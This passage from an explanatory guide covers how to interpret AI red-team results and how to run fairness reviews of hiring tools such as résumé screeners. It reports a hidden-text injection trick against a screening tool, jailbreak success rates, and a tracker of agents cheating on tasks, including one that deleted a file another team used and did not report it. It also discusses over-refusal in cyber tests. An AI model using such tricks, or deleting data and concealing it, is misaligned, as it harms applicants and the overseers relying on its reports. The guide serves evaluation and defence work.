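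The screening tool needs far less than this. It reads documents and returns a number, so a separate copy with no outside connections is enough. More is needed if the provider lets it email applicants or look them up online. An invented applicant called Maria Lopez shares her name with thousands of real people, and an overnight test could invite several of them to interviews. Before they start, the testers should give every invented applicant an email address that the testers control, and check that the tool can't send email to any other address.

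## What red-team results can and cannot prove

The invented hidden-text finding above had an attack success rate of 31%, which is the share of adversarial attempts that produced the harmful result. The finding proves that the trick can work on that version of the tool. It doesn't mean that 31% of applicants will get an interview they don't deserve, because most of them won't try the trick. If one applicant in a hundred hides text, about 3 in every 1,000 applications will get through this way. If a video about the trick spreads and one applicant in ten tries it, that number could rise to about 30.

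Red-teamers look for flaws rather than sampling at random, so their counts are a poor guide to how common each flaw is. In the exercises that Feffer and Sinha reviewed, some testers with limited time kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A report may list forty insults and one leaked address only because insults were easy to provoke.

A clean red-team result shows that one group of testers found no failures, but testers differ greatly in what they find. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which participants try to make AI models break their rules. In one set of contest figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts), but only 1,179 of them succeeded at all. Any of the other three-quarters, testing alone, would have reported a clean result. Some of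 them probably gave up after a few messages, so paid testers may differ less than this.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, whatever the results of the other attempts, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.5%, that probability is about 63% after 200 attempts and over 99% after 1,000.

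A success rate means little unless you know how many attempts an attacker gets. A job applicant usually gets one, while someone with a chatbot account can send 200 messages in an evening.

Similar reasoning limits what a clean result can prove. If testers run n random trials and see no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives a bound of about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%, which is 50 failures for an employer with 5,000 applications. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials.

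This bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the kind of use in question. A provider can learn how its system treats applicants like last year's from 300 of their résumés drawn at random, but 300 attacks invented by one tester mainly show how the system handles the attacks she thought of. Automated testing makes it practical to run many trials, and there are tools for deciding where to run them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released one called optstop, which keeps running trials where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

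### When attempts are not independent

If one résumé layout in 200 always makes the file converter fail and the others never do, the average failure rate is again 0.5%. But submitting the same layout 200 times gives no more information than submitting it once. A tester who picks one layout at random and repeats it therefore has a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure, rather than the 63% chance she would have if each submission had an independent 0.5% chance of failing.

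The hidden-text finding has the same problem to a lesser degree. For comparison, the testers scored 40 unaltered résumés five times each and saw no undeserved high scores. Treating the 200 scores as independent trials puts the upper bound on the rate of such scores at 1.5%. But if a résumé gets much the same score every time, there are effectively only 40 trials, and the bound is about 7%.

Attack attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker, because attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes tests that the research organisation FAR.AI ran in May 2026 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety rules) published for the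 previous model worked without any changes. A tester who sent thousands of plain harmful requests might have measured a low success rate, but it would have understated the success rate for anyone able to look up the jailbreak.

Red teams can also estimate how much a dependable attack costs. FAR.AI did this for four leading models in July, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found dependable attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar figure is easier to compare with an attacker's resources than a percentage is. But failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

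### Current figures from a public tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker at the start of December 2026. Its researchers write the tests and keep them private so that developers can't train models on them. Gray Swan's public contests supply attacks. For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Another test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

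| Model | Chemical weapons: break per attempt | Biological weapons: break per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These are good results by the tracker's standards. By comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Still, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past Astra's chemical safeguards after about 50 tries, and past Neon's after 12. Attempts aren't independent, so these numbers are rough, but they show how little protection a 1.4% success rate per attempt offers if nobody limits the number of attempts.

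Comparisons over time are harder. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with UK AISI in spring 2025, participants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, or 3.4%. The contests used different models and different goals, so the small drop to 2.8% in the newer figures is a poor measure of progress. Averages also hide large differences between models. In the November 2026 contest, the rate ran from 0.3% for the strongest model to 11.4% for the weakest.

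A falling attack success rate could come from more robust models or from a change in who is attacking them. In Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when clever testers could usually break even the best within about a day. He also says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacks on agents take more technical skill.

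### Deciding what counts as a failure

All these percentages depend on what the scorers count as a failure, and two reviewers can disagree about whether the model did anything wrong in the same conversation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, tries to prevent such disagreements.

Before testing starts, the team agrees on a written definition of a violation. Graders then rate each request without seeing the response, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious and a harmless answer makes a malicious one look innocent. They rate the response afterward by asking what else the user would need to cause harm. For example, a user who gets working code only needs to point it at a target, but one who gets an explanation has to write the code first.

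The two ratings together set the severity. A working attack tool is a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

In September 2026 Scale AI ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on six models. The most permissive, a model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. The closed models from leading developers were all under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. An AI judge counted a response as a violation only if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, so a looser definition would have given higher numbers. Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not cover attackers who keep trying after a refusal.

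For some harms, no definition will satisfy everyone. Feffer and Sinha sorted 104 research papers on attacking generative AI and found that 69 dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept in any setting, such as leaks of private data. The provider of the screening tool can define failure more easily, because anyone can check whether an unqualified applicant scored above 80.

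### Errors by judges, and too much caution

Most teams need an AI judge to score thousands of responses, and even a small error rate matters when real violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are real violations. A judge that catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless responses will report about 30 violations. The measured rate is then about 3% instead of 1%, and about two-thirds of the reported violations are false. A judge that misses violations makes the system look safer than it is.

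The simplest check is to give the judge cases with known answers. Failure First's *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong* describes a test of seven AI graders on 10 obvious refusals and 10 obvious cases of harmful help, and calls the results "not reassuring". Twenty cases can expose a bad judge, but a judge that gets all 20 right could still have an error rate of about 14%, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials. People make mistakes too, so it helps to have two of them score the same sample independently and to count how often they disagree.

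Refusals can also be errors. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless to the developers, students and security staff who, according to Oathout and colleagues, are the overwhelming majority of people asking for cybersecurity help. Oathout's team writes each topic in four versions and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. In the screening tool, a filter that rejected every oddly formatted résumé would stop hidden text but also shut out honest applicants whose assistive software produces unusual layouts.

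### Combining severity with likelihood

A severe flaw that almost nobody will trigger may matter less than a moderate one that occurs every day. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a rating scale for jailbreaks that considers both severity and likelihood. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the attack, and how easily someone can use it. Ease of use is a rough measure of how likely an attack is.

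For the screening tool, the provider can try to count the people affected. Suppose 50 of 5,000 applicants hide text in their résumés. If this works 31% of the time, about 15 of them get interviews they don't deserve. Suppose another 200 upload two-column scans, and the tool mixes up the dates badly enough that one in eight of them loses an interview. The date errors then affect 25 people and do more damage than the hidden text.

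Multiplying likelihood by severity works less well for weapons-related flaws, because nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster to within a factor of ten, and one event could outweigh every other finding in the report. It makes more sense to rank those flaws by severity and use likelihood only to break ties.

### What people could do without the system

When a transcript shows a model explaining a dangerous procedure, the added harm depends on what the reader could have done without the model. The best way to measure this is to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups.

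Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

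Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The similar completion rates would have been hard to predict from written tests, on which models of the time beat experts, or from the transcripts, where participants got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

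The trial doesn't prove that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the true success rate with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

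The models are also old. Participants used models from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. A developer releasing a model in December 2026 could reuse the trial's design, but the trial's result is no evidence about the new model.

The baseline for the screening tool is recruiters who read every résumé themselves. The provider could give them the same test files, since they also misread documents and believe false claims. They would believe some of the lies, but white text on a white page wouldn't fool them, so that weakness comes entirely from the tool.

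### Tests that the best models always pass

The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's newest models beat it the first time the institute tested them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

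Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems get full or nearly full marks. A perfect score shows that a model can do what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. These runs don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would also break into a network twice as hard. The score also doesn't show how the two models differ in speed and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

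Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that during the test runs the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the runs don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

A saturated test can still show whether a model has reached a threshold, but not how far the model exceeds it. UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. How far they exceed it matters a lot when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

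Tests now saturate quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's earlier and much weaker network, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. While models still fail, testers can learn more from the number of steps completed than from the pass rate. According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model averaged 16 despite a pass rate of zero.

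Once models score near the maximum on a test, evaluators need harder or newer problems to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, which would explain part of the gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 challenges of graded difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement in the next model.

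### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and Sinha warned in 2024 that red-teaming could become security theater, meaning a show of safety that reassures regulators without proving much. They reviewed six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the public accounts gave examples of what the testers had found, and readers often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

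The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Feffer and Sinha found their cases through published reports and news stories. A company that drops a model after a bad review has little reason to publish a report. Feffer and Sinha also conceded that in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged the scepticism and argued from experience that red-teaming imitates real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond what a model's safety benchmarks can measure. That is a good reason to do the work, but a company describing its own practice can't settle how well the work is done. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) accepted that red-teaming is part of the solution but called it a small part of a fuller set of tools.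 The criticism seems fair against a company that offers "we red-teamed it" as proof of safety, but it has much less force against a team that reports a particular flaw and how to reproduce it.

Giving the same system to several teams and comparing the flaws they find would provide better evidence. Few such comparisons have been published, and Gray Swan's contest figures show only that people's success rates vary widely. But a provider can make its own comparison by hiring two teams that don't see each other's notes.

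Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and a second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain. If the lists shared only 2 flaws, the same calculation would give a total of 150, with more than 100 still to find. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The estimate tends to be too low for red-teaming, because both teams find the easy flaws first.

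## How a fairness review of a decision system is carried out

A fairness reviewer decides which outcomes and groups to compare, gets the data, then chooses a measure and calculates it. The reviewer then tries to find out what causes any gap between the groups and whether anything justifies it.

### The decision and the people it affects

For the résumé-scoring tool, the favourable outcome could be a score of 80 or more, an interview or a job offer. The choice can change what the review finds. If the tool scores men and women alike but recruiters overrule high scores more often for women, the tool's impact ratio will look fine but the employer's won't, so both ratios are worth measuring.

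Some of the people affected never appear in the employer's data. The campaign group Global Witness studied how Facebook delivers job adverts in France. Women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% for mechanics' jobs, though the adverts didn't target either sex. Dutch and French equality bodies both found the delivery system discriminatory in 2025 (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). A garage that compared its own applicants might find nothing wrong, because few women had seen the advert.

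Article 27 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires some deployers to do this step in writing. Once the high-risk duties apply, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must describe the groups a system is likely to affect and the specific harms each group could suffer. An ordinary private employer has no such duty, but the exercise takes an afternoon and is hard to do well after the data has been collected.

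### Groups, including combined ones

Most reviewers start with sex, race, age and disability. Checking each characteristic separately can miss a disparity that affects a combination of them. Suppose a tool selects 30% of Black men, 10% of Black women, 10% of white men and 30% of white women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. Its overall selection rate is 20% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The impact ratios for sex and for race are therefore both 1.0, even though the tool selects Black women at a third of the rate of Black men.

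Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring combined groups directly, but notes that the number of combinations grows quickly and many of the groups become too small to measure. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and two disability categories make 80 groups, so 1,000 applicants would leave an average of 12 or 13 people in each. A reviewer can pick a few combinations in advance, based on known patterns of discrimination, and treat the rest as leads to follow up when more data arrives.

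### Data on protected characteristics

An employer can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The simplest way to find out is a voluntary form, with the answers stored separately and kept from both the tool and the recruiters. Many people leave it blank. In the hiring data behind *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. If people who decline to answer differ from those who answer, the measured ratio could be wrong in either direction.

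A tool can discriminate even without data on protected characteristics such as sex, because it can use proxies, which are details that correlate with those characteristics. For example, a model can infer something about an applicant's sex from a career break or membership of a women's football team. Some companies would prefer not to ask applicants about protected characteristics because they believe a tool can't discriminate on information it doesn't have, but without that data they can't see the effect of the proxies.

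In the EU, data protection law complicates the task. It restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, sex and age are not among them, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups. For the special categories, this year's amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets six conditions:

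1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
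6. The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The Act already had a similar permission, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models, where bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It doesn't oblige these additional organisations to look for bias. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the permission was extended because deployers can also cause bias, as can tools outside the high-risk tier, such as some that score applications for permits. The permission also applies before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare for them. Mondaq reported that, while the law was still a proposal, EU data protection authorities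 asked for the permission to be clearly limited to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

The fourth condition may hinder outside audits because, read literally, it prevents a provider from giving ethnicity data to an independent evaluator. The evaluator could instead write the analysis code for the provider to run, and the provider would share only group totals. The evaluator would then have to trust the provider's data, which is part of what an audit is meant to check.

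### Datasets built from two sources

The first condition requires providers to consider substitutes for real sensitive data. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. A bank might know its customers' savings, occupations and loan outcomes but not their race. A census shows how race and occupation are related. The bank can use occupation to link the two datasets and generate artificial customers with all four attributes. It can then run its loan model on them and compare the results by race.

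To test the idea, the researchers took three public datasets on income, reoffending and credit risk that included protected characteristics. They split each into two files with only one column in common, built artificial data from the two files, and compared it with real data they had held back. Fairness measures calculated on the artificial data were close to those calculated on the real data.

The method depends on a strong assumption, though. In its simplest version, the bank assumes that race is unrelated to savings or loan outcomes among people with the same occupation. Suppose its model approves 60% of white nurses and 40% of Black nurses because the white nurses have more savings. The artificial data assigns race to nurses without regard to savings, so the model will approve both groups at about the same rate, which hides the disparity. The linking columns also made the tests easier.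 In the income data, one of these columns was relationship status, where categories such as "husband" and "wife" largely reveal a person's sex. Constructed data could be useful for a first look, but finding no disparity in it is only weak evidence that the real tool is fair.

### Three families of measures

Most fairness measures belong to one of three families. To write them down, let A be an applicant's group, let Y be 1 if the applicant is suitable for the job and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the tool puts the applicant forward and 0 if not. Then P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the tool puts forward a member of group a.

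- **Independence** requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). The impact ratio measures how far a tool is from this.
- **Separation** requires equal error rates. Suitable people must have the same chance of selection in both groups, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), and so must unsuitable people, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). These two chances are the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate.
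- **Sufficiency** requires a result to mean the same thing in both groups. Among the people put forward, the same share must be suitable: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). Strictly, the same must hold among the people rejected. For a score S, the condition is that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same in every group at each score s.

Independence is the easiest to check because it needs only the tool's decisions. The other two also need Y, whether each applicant would have been good at the job, and employers rarely find that out about the people they rejected. A reviewer can ask experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores, or use the performance ratings of people already hired. Both methods are imperfect. If managers have underrated women for years, a tool could have equal error rates when measured against their ratings and still underrate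 women.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 40% of the first group and 20% of the second are suitable. These percentages are the base rates, meaning the actual frequency of the predicted outcome in each group. The tool puts forward 75% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people in both groups, so it satisfies separation exactly.

| | First group | Second group |
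|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Suitable and put forward | 300 | 150 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 600 | 800 |
| Unsuitable but put forward | 60 | 80 |
| Total put forward | 360 | 230 |
| Selection rate | 36% | 23% |
| Share of those put forward who are suitable | 83% | 65% |

The tool fails both of the other tests. Its impact ratio is 0.64, and interviewed candidates from the second group are twice as likely to be unsuitable as those from the first.

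This follows from the arithmetic, not from a defect in the tool. With base rate b, true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the share of selected people who are suitable is tb / (tb + f(1 − b)). If t and f are the same in both groups, the group with the lower b has the lower share, unless the tool never selects anyone unsuitable.

Improving one measure makes another worse. To raise the share of suitable people among those put forward from the second group from 65% to 83%, while still finding 150 suitable people, the tool would have to cut the number of unsuitable people it puts forward from 80 to 30. The group's false-positive rate would fall to 3.75%, so an unsuitable person in the first group would be almost three times as likely to get an interview as one in the second. The tool could instead give both groups a selection rate of 36% by putting forward another 130 people from the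 second group, but at most 50 of them could be suitable.

The dispute over these measures became famous because of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer replied that its scores were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica was measuring separation, while the developer was measuring sufficiency. Grazioso and colleagues explain that both claims can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

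A reviewer can't decide by mathematics alone which measure to give up, but the purpose of the system narrows the choice. If a disease is more common in one sex, doctors don't want a test to diagnose it equally often in men and women. They care more about missed cases and false alarms. In hiring, people disagree largely about how far to trust the measure of suitability. Equal selection rates force the employer to pass over better applicants if the 40% and 20% reflect real differences in ability to do the job. But if those figures reflect who got training or good reviews in the past, a tool with equal error rates will keep favoring the people who had those advantages. A reviewer should report all three measures where the data allows, and say in advance which one will decide whether the tool passes.

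### Decisions with more than two outcomes

The formulas above assume a yes-or-no decision, but many systems sort people into several categories, such as credit tiers or levels of medical urgency. Reviewers usually simplify by comparing one category with all the others combined, which can hide differences in the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

Suppose the screening tool sorts applicants into "interview", "reserve list" and "reject". Among 100 men and 100 women who deserve an interview, it gives one to 80 of each. Of the 20 men it gets wrong, 18 go on the reserve list and 2 are rejected. Of the 20 women, 2 go on the reserve list and 18 are rejected. A yes-or-no measure shows a 20% error rate for both sexes, though most of the misclassified men may still be interviewed and most of the misclassified women won't be. Grazioso and colleagues propose measures that compare each kind of mistake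 separately, and have published open-source software that calculates them.

A score from 0 to 100 raises a similar problem because employers can choose different cut-offs. The tool might treat two groups alike at 80 and very differently at 60, so the reviewer should calculate the ratio at every cut-off that employers are likely to use.

### The four-fifths rule and chance

An impact ratio can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, particularly when there are few applicants. If a company selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. In US practice, reviewers therefore also check statistical significance, meaning whether chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

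The standard calculation divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount that chance would typically produce. If the rates are s₁ and s₂, the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and p is the selection rate for everyone together, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

A z of 1.96 or more in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. For the tool that put forward 100 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women, the overall selection rate p is 0.17 and z is about 2.5, so the gap is significant as well as large. With a tenth as many applicants (10 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women), the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to 0.8 and the gap is no longer significant.

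A non-significant result doesn't show that the tool is fair. In the smaller example, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, so the data is compatible with both severe discrimination against women and a strong preference for them. Even in the larger example, the interval is wide, running from 0.53 to 0.93. Reporting this range is more informative than a "pass" or "fail", and the employer can use it to judge whether it needs more data.

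In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 20% of 50,000 men and 19% of 50,000 women, z is about 4, yet the ratio is 0.95 and few people would call the difference serious. The rule can also fail to flag a large difference in rejection rates when a tool selects most applicants. Selection rates of 98% and 90% give a passing ratio of 0.92, although members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

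### How pooling hides a disparity

The result also depends on which decisions the reviewer counts together. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 40 from A and 60 from B for the first job, and 60 from A and 40 from B for the second. The impact ratio is 0.67 for each job, with A disadvantaged in the first and B in the second. If the reviewer combines the two jobs, the tool has selected 100 of 200 applicants from each group, and the ratio is 1.0.

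The choice of whether to pool data matters most for companies that sell one product to many employers. A vendor that pools all its customers' data may honestly report no unfair disparity overall, even when the product produces one at several of those customers.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in real hiring data. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications. It let the researchers use the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto their work.

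Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers were likely to reject the others without a person looking at them.

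With all positions pooled, every group passed the four-fifths rule. The lowest selection rate, for Black applicants, was 90% of the rate for white applicants. Pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis. Bommasani's team then tested each position separately, following US guidelines, and counted a failure only if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the gap between them was statistically significant.

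| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions that fail | Positions that fail after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The last column corrects for the number of tests, because some positions will fail by chance when hundreds are tested. The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. It removes nearly all the failures for Hispanic applicants but leaves more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants.

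The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.) Had the models recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have moved forward.

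Grouping the positions by occupation again hid almost all of this. Architecture and engineering was the only field where the combined ratio still fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The researchers therefore recommend that auditors test each position. They criticise New York City's bias audit guidance, which appears to tell vendors to merge data from several employers. Many positions, however, have too few applicants to test. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people in a group had stated their race, and they expect their totals to be too low as a result.

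The pymetrics models had no access to names or résumés, and the company aimed to remove bias from each one before use. But the people who applied for a job may have differed from those in the data pymetrics used to check its model. If so, a fairness review done before release needs to be repeated once real applicants arrive.

The study doesn't show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and couldn't see whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory model available. They also didn't know how employers used the recommendations, and some employers received finer grades than yes or no. Games may differ from résumé screening, so the failure rates don't estimate how often a tool built on a language model would fail. The finding about pooling applies more readily to such tools, since it depends on how a reviewer combines the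 results.

### People rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also tracked individual applicants across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%.

Even if decisions were independent, some people would be rejected four times in a row. With an average rejection rate of 41.8%, this would happen to about 3% of people (0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418). The researchers did this calculation more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications they examined, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

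This is partly because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad session affected their applications to other employers too. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one company and gave an applicant the same score each time.

But good judges should also agree more often than chance, because some applicants are weaker than others. The researchers tried to address this with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the economists had made the applicants about equally attractive, so the companies had little difference in quality to agree on. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the vendor than it first appears.

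In a simulation that offers better evidence, the team had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained usable results for 939. Each of these applicants got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so everyone was suitable for something by the tool's own standard. People applying to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

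An impact ratio can't detect when the same people are rejected everywhere, because those people may have no protected characteristic in common. A vendor whose résumé-scoring tool serves many employers could check for this by counting how often the same person is rejected by all of them.

### Finding the cause

After finding a gap, the reviewer breaks it down by subgroup. For the screening tool that put forward 20% of men and 14% of women, she might divide the applicants by whether they have a career break.

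| | Men put forward | Women put forward |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 92 of 400 (23%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |
| Career break | 8 of 100 (8%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 500 (20%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |

Men and women with the same kind of career history score equally well, so the overall gap in scores comes from how the tool treats career breaks, which more of the women have had. The reviewer can confirm this by scoring the same résumés again with the breaks filled in.

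Grazioso and colleagues warn providers against stopping there and reporting that the tool treats men and women equally once career history is taken into account, since adjusting for a proxy can hide a real disparity. The adjustment is fair only if a career break is a legitimate reason to prefer someone else, and reviewers can't tell that from the table.

### Justification and less discriminatory alternatives

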